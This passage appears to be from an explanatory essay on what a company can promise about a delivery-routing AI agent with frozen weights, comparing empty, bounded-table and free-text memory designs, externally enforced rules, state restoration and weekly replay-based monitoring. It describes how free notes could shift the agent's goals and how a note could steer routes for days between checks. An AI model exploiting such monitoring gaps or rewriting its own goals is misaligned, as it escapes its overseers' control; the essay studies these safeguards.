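If the agent's core is frozen and its memory is empty at the start of every session, the company can promise that the thousandth session will begin in the same state as the ones it tested. The failure rate it measured before release remains a fair estimate as long as the messages and deliveries resemble those in the tests. A bad session also cannot affect the next one. The company still cannot promise that the agent will behave well when it receives a message nobody tested, and the weights may contain unwanted tendencies from training. The agent will also make the same mistake in the evening district every day, because it cannot remember when people are home.

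With a bounded memory, the company can promise more if it also limits the kind of information the agent may store. Suppose the agent can record only one of four values for each of 500 addresses: home in the morning, in the afternoon, in the evening, or unknown. This takes 1,000 bits, so there are still about 10^301 possible memories. But if the code uses each entry only to set the delivery window for that address, the company can learn the windows any memory would produce with 2,000 checks, one for each value at each address. The complete routes depend on all the entries together, so the company would have to test those by sampling.

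A limit on size alone gives much less protection. The sentence "what the company really cares about is fuel" has 43 characters, or 344 bits, so it would easily fit in the same 1,000 bits of free text. The table of addresses cannot hold that sentence or any other statement of a goal, and the agent cannot regroup its customers by account. The table can still contain false entries, but correcting them corrects the delivery windows. However, the agent also cannot record anything its designers did not anticipate, such as a customer's request to leave parcels with a neighbour.

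If the agent writes its memory freely, its notes can change its methods as well as its facts, for the reasons given in the interpreter argument. The company can then promise only what will hold no matter what the notes contain. For example, it can promise that the rule about departure times will hold, provided that every order to the vans is checked against the rule and the agent cannot edit it. The company can also promise to return the agent to its tested state, but only if it restores everything the agent could have changed, because restoring the self-description alone was not enough in Tallam's experiment.

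Frozen weights also help with monitoring. The company can copy the agent's current notes into a second agent with the same weights and run that copy through 300 simulated evenings. This tests the agent's actual memory, so nobody has to guess its contents before launch. The result is valid until the notes change. If the company runs the test every Sunday and the agent writes "keep routes short" on a Monday, that note may affect the vans' routes for six days before anyone checks.
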